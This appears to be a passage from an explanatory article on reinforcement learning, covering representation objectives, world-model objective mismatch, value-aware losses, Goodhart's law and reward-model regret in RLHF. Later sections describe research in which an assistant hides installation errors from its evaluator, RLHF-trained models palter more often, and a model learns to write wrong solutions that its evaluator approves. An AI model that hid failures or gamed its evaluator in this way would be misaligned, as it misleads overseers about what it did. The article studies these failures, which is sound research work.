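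They then tested the objectives in a video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each set of features on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them and trained an agent on top. The inverse features encoded the fruit's position poorly, since the paddle can't affect it, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open at the right moment. The gripper's next position depends only on the next action, and the state-only features predicted its position no better than chance. The forward features worked in both games. Randomly coloured circles in the background made the failures worse, presumably because features that weren't trained to encode the fruit or the gripper encoded the circles instead.

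The guarantee for the forward objective assumes that the data cover every state and that the features can hold everything predictable, even things that have nothing to do with the task. Rakelly and colleagues list this last requirement as the objective's main weakness. A network with limited capacity has to leave out some of what is predictable, and nothing in the forward objective makes it keep the parts that matter for reward. The insufficient objectives may also do well in practice. For instance, the state-only objective is sufficient if the environment and the agent's policy are both deterministic.

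### World models and objective mismatch

Limited capacity is a more familiar problem for agents that learn a *world model*, a function that predicts what happens after each action. The agent uses these predictions to estimate values or to plan. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low if the model gives high probability to what happened. A model that predicts better by this measure may not lead to better control, a problem researchers call *objective mismatch*.

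Suppose the parcel robot's model can track either a billboard that shows one of eight equally common pictures or a traffic light that is red half the time, but not both. The current state determines the next picture and the next light, so the model could learn to predict either. Predicting the billboard lowers the likelihood loss by 3 bits per step, while predicting the light lowers it by only 1. The model with the lowest loss therefore tracks the billboard, and a robot that plans with it can't predict whether the light will be red when it crosses. The code-length counterexample fails in the same way, because its objective also counted bits regardless of how much reward depended on them.

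*Value-aware* losses address this by comparing predicted values instead of predicted states. A loss that Farahmand proposed in 2018 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[V(\hat x')] - \mathbb{E}[V(x')]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat x'$ is the next state according to the model, $x'$ is the real one and $V$ is the agent's current value function. If the billboard has no effect on value, mistakes about it cost nothing. If the loss is zero in a state, looking one step ahead from there with the model gives the same result as looking ahead in the real environment.

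The best-known loss of this type comes from MuZero, an agent that learned Go, chess and Atari games without knowing their rules. For a model that looks one step ahead, it is

$$\bigl[V(\hat x') - (r'' + \gamma V(x''))\bigr]^2,$$

where $r''$ and $x''$ are the reward and state that follow the real $x'$. The target is a bootstrapped estimate of the value of $x'$. MuZero uses this one loss to train both the model and the value function.

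### A bias towards predictable models

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, asked whether these losses are *calibrated*, meaning that whatever minimises the training loss also minimises the loss the designer cares about. They proved that the losses are not calibrated if the model is random and training uses samples from it, as it does in practice. The average of the sampled loss is

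$$\mathcal{L} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{model}}[V(\hat x')] + \text{a constant},$$

so the model can lower its loss by making less varied predictions. The Bellman error has a similar variance term.

Their proof establishes that a harmful case exists without working through one, but a coin-like example is enough. Suppose a step leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, and that the model can predict only these two states. If it predicts the first with probability $q$, the average squared difference between a predicted value and an observed one is

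$$0.4\,q + 0.6\,(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.2\,q.$$

The correct model, with $q = 0.6$, has a loss of 0.48. A model that always predicts the better state has a loss of 0.40, the lowest possible. An agent that plans with this second model expects a return of 1 from the step, but the true average is 0.6, so it refuses any sure reward between 0.6 and 1. This can reduce its average return by up to 0.4, even though the correct model was available and the agent had unlimited data.

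Averaging several samples from the model before comparing them with the observed value reduces the bias. In this example, the minimum moves from $q = 1$ to 0.7 with two samples and to about 0.61 with ten. Voelcker and colleagues remove the bias entirely by estimating the variance of the model's predictions and subtracting the amount it adds to the loss. The agent can draw any number of extra samples because they come from its own model, unlike the second sample needed for the Bellman error.

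Subtracting the variance doesn't fix MuZero's loss for its other use, learning the values. The problem remains even with a perfect model and a separate estimate for each of the two next states. The loss pairs a state drawn from the model with a target that comes from a separately drawn real state. Whichever state the model produces, the target averages 0.6, so the loss is lowest when both states have an estimate of 0.6. The agent then gives both states the same value, as if they shared a feature, even though it can tell them apart. Its estimate for the step before them is correct, but it would rate an action certain to lead to the better state the same as one certain to lead to the worse. An earlier analysis, *λ-models* (2023), also found that MuZero's joint training is biased in random environments, even when the set of possible models includes the true one. Voelcker and colleagues recommend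 using the corrected loss only for the model and learning the values by ordinary temporal-difference methods.

Both problems come from randomness in the model, not in the environment. Most agents of this kind use a deterministic model. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can be enough even in a random environment, provided it predicts a single state whose value equals the average over the possible next states, such as a state worth 0.6 in the example. To guarantee that this state exists, their proof assumes that the states form a connected space and that values vary continuously over it, but no such state exists when there are only two possible next states.

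Many recent agents add a second loss that trains the model to predict the next state's features directly. A deterministic model then tends to predict the average of the possible features, and the value computed from that average can differ from the expected value. If a robot is equally likely to pass a pillar on the left or the right, both outcomes may be good, but the average position is inside the pillar. The two losses agree only if value is a linear function of the features plus a constant.

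### Tests of the corrected losses

Voelcker and colleagues first compared the losses on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments with a fixed policy, using models too simple to represent every transition. In nearly deterministic environments, the correction did not help. With more randomness, the corrected version of Farahmand's loss reliably gave the most accurate values. The uncorrected MuZero loss did poorly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random. This fits the claim that the model's own randomness causes the problem. These tests measured only the accuracy of the values.

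A second set of experiments measured the return in seven tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. Correcting the MuZero loss clearly improved performance for the humanoid and made less difference for the dog. Correcting Farahmand's loss, which trained only the model, had a smaller effect. The theory predicts this, since the MuZero loss also distorts the values. A deterministic model with Farahmand's loss did best for the humanoid, but random models outperformed deterministic ones for the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness in the model can make it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors, so a loss that pushes a model towards predictability may remove useful randomness as well as introduce a bias.

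The humanoid tasks also show a limit of training a model on values alone. Farahmand's loss was stable on its own, but the agent needed the added feature-prediction loss to achieve more than trivial performance. Early in training, the value function is still poor, so a model trained only to reproduce its outputs has little to learn from. Predicting features gives the model something to learn in the meantime, though some of what it learns may be irrelevant to the return.

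## Coarse human feedback, learned rewards and Goodhart's law

The failures described so far look like Goodhart's law, but the name covers several mechanisms, and some fit the examples better than others.

Goodhart originally observed, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more generally, as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguish four variants.

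| Variant | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise | The top score in an exam usually includes some luck |
| Extremal | Selection leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | Windmills slow down the wind that a model predicted |
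| Adversarial | Another actor with different goals undermines the proxy | People supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

### Testing the corridor against the four variants

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of selection, someone keeps only the options that score above a threshold on the proxy. In the corridor, the options are the possible values of the shared estimate, the proxy is a low value error, and the goal is a high return. Suppose the corridor has five states and the estimate is equally likely to be any number whose value error is within a limit. The greedy policy's average return is then as follows.

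| Limit on the value error | Permitted estimates | Average return with +1 on the left | Average return with −1 on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −7 to 13 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| 9.17 | 0 to 6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

With −1 on the left, tightening the limit improves the return until it reaches its maximum of 0, but with +1 on the left, every tightening makes the return worse. In the second case, training has no early stage where a lower loss goes with a higher return, so there is no relationship that later breaks down. The relationship exists only across environments, and a designer who has seen lower losses produce better policies elsewhere wrongly expects the same here.

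The regressional variant fits the corridor poorly. In its simple model, the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, so an option with a higher score still has a higher expected goal value. If both have mean 0 and the same variance, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, which is less than its score but more than an option that scores 3 is worth. Stricter selection therefore never hurts on average in this model, but it does in the corridor. The score for going right does contain an error of 2, and the greedy policy picks the action with the highest score, errors included. But that error isn't noise, because it is the same every time.

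The extremal variant is closer to the corridor example. Manheim and Garrabrant give underfitting as a typical cause in machine learning, such as fitting a simple curve to a complicated relationship. Using one number for five different values is a very simple case of underfitting. In their account, however, selection then moves the system out of the region where the approximation worked, whereas the corridor agent passes through state 1 in every episode, so its data cover the state it needs to evaluate.

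Young and Sutton's worst case is a better example of the extremal variant, because the greedy policy moves the agent from states where the value estimates are exact to states where the same estimates are wrong. It also has a causal element, because the policy determines both the return and the states that the loss covers. This is clearest in their oscillating example, where acting on an estimate changes the data and hence the estimate.

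Neither environment has a second actor with goals of its own, so the adversarial variant doesn't apply.

One can reasonably argue against calling this Goodhart's law. The designer specified the right reward, no agent exploits a flaw in it, and in the corridor with +1 on the left the loss doesn't start as a good guide and then become a bad one. One could say instead that the designer fitted the wrong quantity, the average value rather than the entrance value, and that this statistical mistake has an exact correction. But Manheim and Garrabrant's definition doesn't require a faulty reward or an agent that exploits it, and the label is a useful warning that a falling loss is not evidence of better behaviour. The label is less helpful for choosing a repair. Early stopping is a common response to Goodhart's law, but it is unreliable in the corridor, where changing the loss works better.

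Eberhard and colleagues draw no conclusion about *AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and their impact statement singles out no consequence for society. Any link between the corridor and alignment is therefore an interpretation of their result.

### When the reward is the proxy

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the more familiar case of a faulty reward. They train agents on a proxy reward and track how well the agents do on the true reward. The agents can tell all the states apart, so aggregation does not affect the results.

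They scale both rewards so that the worst policy returns 0 and the best returns 1. They then increase the *optimisation pressure* $\lambda$ from 0, which gives a random policy, to 1, which gives the best policy for the proxy. Their main measure is the *normalised drop height*,

$$\max_{\lambda} J_0(\pi_\lambda) - J_0(\pi_1),$$

where $J_0(\pi_\lambda)$ is the true return of the policy at pressure $\lambda$. If the true return peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, for example, the drop height is 0.2.

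Karwowski and colleagues tested grids, cliffs, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended the two to get ten proxies at different distances from it. The true return dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This percentage depends on the chosen mix of environments and random rewards, so it doesn't measure how often the effect occurs with rewards that people design. The drop height also misses some bad proxies, because it is 0 when a proxy leads steadily to a mediocre policy, even though the regret may be large.

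In the five-state corridor with +1 on the left, the training run that starts with an estimate of 0 has a drop height of 1 (in unscaled returns), while the run that starts with an estimate of 5 has a drop height of 0, even though both end with the same policy.

### Why the true return turns down

Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The *occupancy measure* of a policy lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount. The return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

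A simple example is a cleaning robot that decides once whether to wait, sweep or mop. The true rewards for these actions are 0, 1 and 2, but the proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 1. The robot starts by choosing at random, then changes its probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Stage | Wait | Sweep | Mop | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |
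| Waiting reaches zero | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first the robot replaces waiting with sweeping, which raises both the proxy and the true return. When the probability of waiting reaches zero, the path has reached a side of the shape and has to turn. The robot can then raise the proxy only by replacing mopping with sweeping, which lowers the true return.

In general, if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises until the path first reaches a side. The angle here is 60 degrees, measured after projecting both rewards onto the directions in which the policy can change. Each time the path turns, the true return may start to fall. This is less likely when the rewards are closer together.

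This picture leads to a stopping rule. The designer supplies an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the rewards and stops when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\times\text{length of the projected proxy}.$$

For the cleaning robot, the projected proxy has a length of 1.41. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 before the turn and 0.71 after it. With $\theta$ at 60 degrees, the threshold is 1.22, so the robot stops at the turn, where the true return is 1.33, the highest on its path. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was under 30 degrees would let the robot continue, and the true return would fall to 1.

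The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. If the cleaning robot's proxy were correct, stopping at the turn would give up a sixth of the available return. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

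The rule doesn't apply to the corridor because it requires both objectives to be linear functions of the same occupancy measure, and the corridor's return is a step function of the estimate. The corridor also has no gap between a proxy reward and a true one for $\theta$ to bound.

### Low error with high regret

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a policy is then trained to score well on that model. Developers use RLHF to train language models such as ChatGPT. A low training loss for the reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy.

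Suppose one in 10,000 of a language model's answers to a question is a fabrication, with a true reward of 0. The rest are split evenly between weak answers, with a reward of 0.4, and good ones, with a reward of 0.8. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the fabrication, which it scores as 1. Its mean squared error on the model's answers is only 0.0001, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always produces the fabrication, so its regret is 0.8. If the fabrication were ten times rarer, the error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 0.8.

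A weaker form of optimisation, *best-of-N sampling*, draws N answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest score.

| N | Chance of returning the fabrication | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

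The learned reward rises throughout optimisation, while the true reward rises and then collapses. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, with the same structure as Young and Sutton's worst case. The loss weights each answer by how often the old policy gives it, and optimisation turns a rare answer into the usual one.

If the error is at most $\delta$ for every possible answer, the policy that maximises the learned reward has regret at most $2\delta$, because the best answer can score at most $\delta$ too low and the chosen one at most $\delta$ too high. A small average error can also keep regret low if the new policy stays close to the old one. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so it can multiply the average error by at most N. In the example, this increase is harmless when N is 10 but not when N is 10,000.

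*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) turns this into a general bound on regret, which depends on N, the reward model's error and *coverage*, meaning how much probability the original model gives to the answers that the comparison policy produces. If the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, the lowest regret that best-of-N can guarantee scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Making $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller therefore makes the guaranteed regret only a hundred times smaller.

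The result also depends on how one measures success. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-N is suboptimal for the expected reward but optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, for the *win rate*, which is how often its answer beats a competitor's. Both results are worst-case theorems and don't measure the gap for a particular language model.

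Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the gap with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it ranked pairs of answers as the true reward did. To measure how much was lost by using the proxy, they optimised one policy for the proxy and another for the true reward and compared how much each policy improved.

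More accurate proxies generally led to better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation, which changes the policy more aggressively. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, although many researchers would call it moderate. More worryingly for anyone choosing a reward model, proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret. For mathematics prompts, accuracy barely predicted the result of policy optimisation, with a correlation of about 0.15.

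The reward model's accuracy was most informative for policy optimisation when the test pairs contrasted highly ranked answers with middling ones, and for best-of-N when they contrasted middling answers with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger optimisation produces better-ranked answers, so the reward model has to be accurate on those. They also found that accuracy predicted regret better when the test included more answers to each prompt.

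They compared their results with the regressional variant's predictions for normally distributed rewards and noise. In that case, accuracy determines how far the proxy and the true reward diverge, but the trained reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently. Noise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. One limitation is that the experiment's "true" reward is another reward model rather than a person's judgement.

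### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A reward model can also be wrong because the people whose feedback trains it are wrong. In the corridor, the agent has a coarse view of the world. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the reverse case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, where the agent sees the full state but the people who judge it see only part of what happened.

They assume that an evaluator who sees a record $o$ has beliefs about which histories $s$ could have produced it, and judges the record by the average

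$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

where $B(s \mid o)$ is the believed probability of a history and $G(s)$ is its true return. The evaluator usually prefers the record with the higher average, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Given enough comparisons, standard RLHF learns this average and treats it as the true return.

The formula has the same form as the feature value that Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proposed in 1994. Here, however, the averaging affects the reward, and the weights come from a person's beliefs instead of how often the agent visits each state.

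In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a computer and the evaluator reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers gives a reward of 1. The assistant can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log and subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden errors.

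If only the drivers appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely. The true return is 1 if the assistant stopped and −5 if it hid a failure, so the evaluator estimates a return of −2. If the failure is visible, the true return is −4 and the evaluator estimates it correctly. Hiding the failure therefore lowers the true return by 1 and raises the evaluator's estimate by 2.

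The next table gives the average returns in two settings. The *suspicion* is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when a log has no CUDA message.

| Policy | True return (success ½, suspicion ½) | Apparent return | True return (success 0.1, suspicion 0.9) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
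| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the selected policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and makes them overestimate the return by more. With these rewards, the assistant stops hiding errors once the suspicion exceeds 5/6.

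Making human evaluators more suspicious does not always help. In the second setting, an installation is likely to fail, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping looks like a cover-up to the evaluators, so RLHF selects a policy that openly attempts the installation, even though it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the assistant gives up true return to avoid being underestimated.

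They prove that these two effects cover every case of the problem in which the evaluator's view is a fixed function of the state. Suppose one policy is optimal only for the apparent return and another is optimal only for the true return. The first policy then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. Optimising the apparent return is enough for this result, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

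Hiding an error fits Goodhart's law better than the corridor example does. It changes the log without improving the installation, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class as *metric manipulation*, a form of the causal variant. It also resembles the cobra example, because the feedback rewards a clean log and the agent gets one in a way the evaluator overlooked.

### Correcting for the evaluator's view

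If the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs, the training loss can account for them. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their software examples. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the method that modeled these beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't fully determine the return.

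In the first setting of the table, the corrected method still led the agent to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the error messages were on, so the evaluator's comparisons reveal only an average of the two returns. Both returns are 11, but if the evaluator considers the two histories equally likely, returns of 2 with the messages on and 20 with them off would produce the same feedback. More comparisons can't rule out these values, and an agent that learned them would prefer to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the *ambiguity* and give an exact condition for when it disappears. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return.

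In practice, the beliefs are hard to specify because they differ from person to person and nobody holds a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter for reward. They also discuss combining many low-effort judgements of partial records with a few high-effort judgements of complete ones, or letting evaluators question the system about what they can't see. The last option requires a way to ensure truthful answers, which is an unsolved problem. Their simplest recommendation is to let evaluators see the full state wherever possible.

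### Evidence from language models

The experiments by Lang and colleagues use small, fully specified environments, so they confirm the theory but don't show how common the problem is in language models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some evidence from larger systems. It compares language models before and after RLHF on four kinds of language that show disregard for the truth, such as unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a benchmark in which the model acts as an assistant in a marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language became substantially more frequent. On questions about politics, the increases ranged from about 4% for paltering to about 10% for weasel words.

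We would expect this if evaluators reward answers for how they look. But the comparison doesn't vary how much the evaluators can see, so it can't separate the effect of missing information from other causes, such as a preference for confident answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on reasoning problems without an answer key. An evaluator model answers general questions about each solution, and its answers determine the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved, and its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the problem.

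Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. This supports adding a few fully informed judgements to many less informed ones, at least for problems with checkable answers. It doesn't show that such a small share would be enough for open-ended tasks, where even an expert may be unable to give the correct answer.

Neither experiment tests the corridor's averaging failure, because both used an imperfect reward. The argument that language models trained on a correct reward can fail this way is still theoretical.
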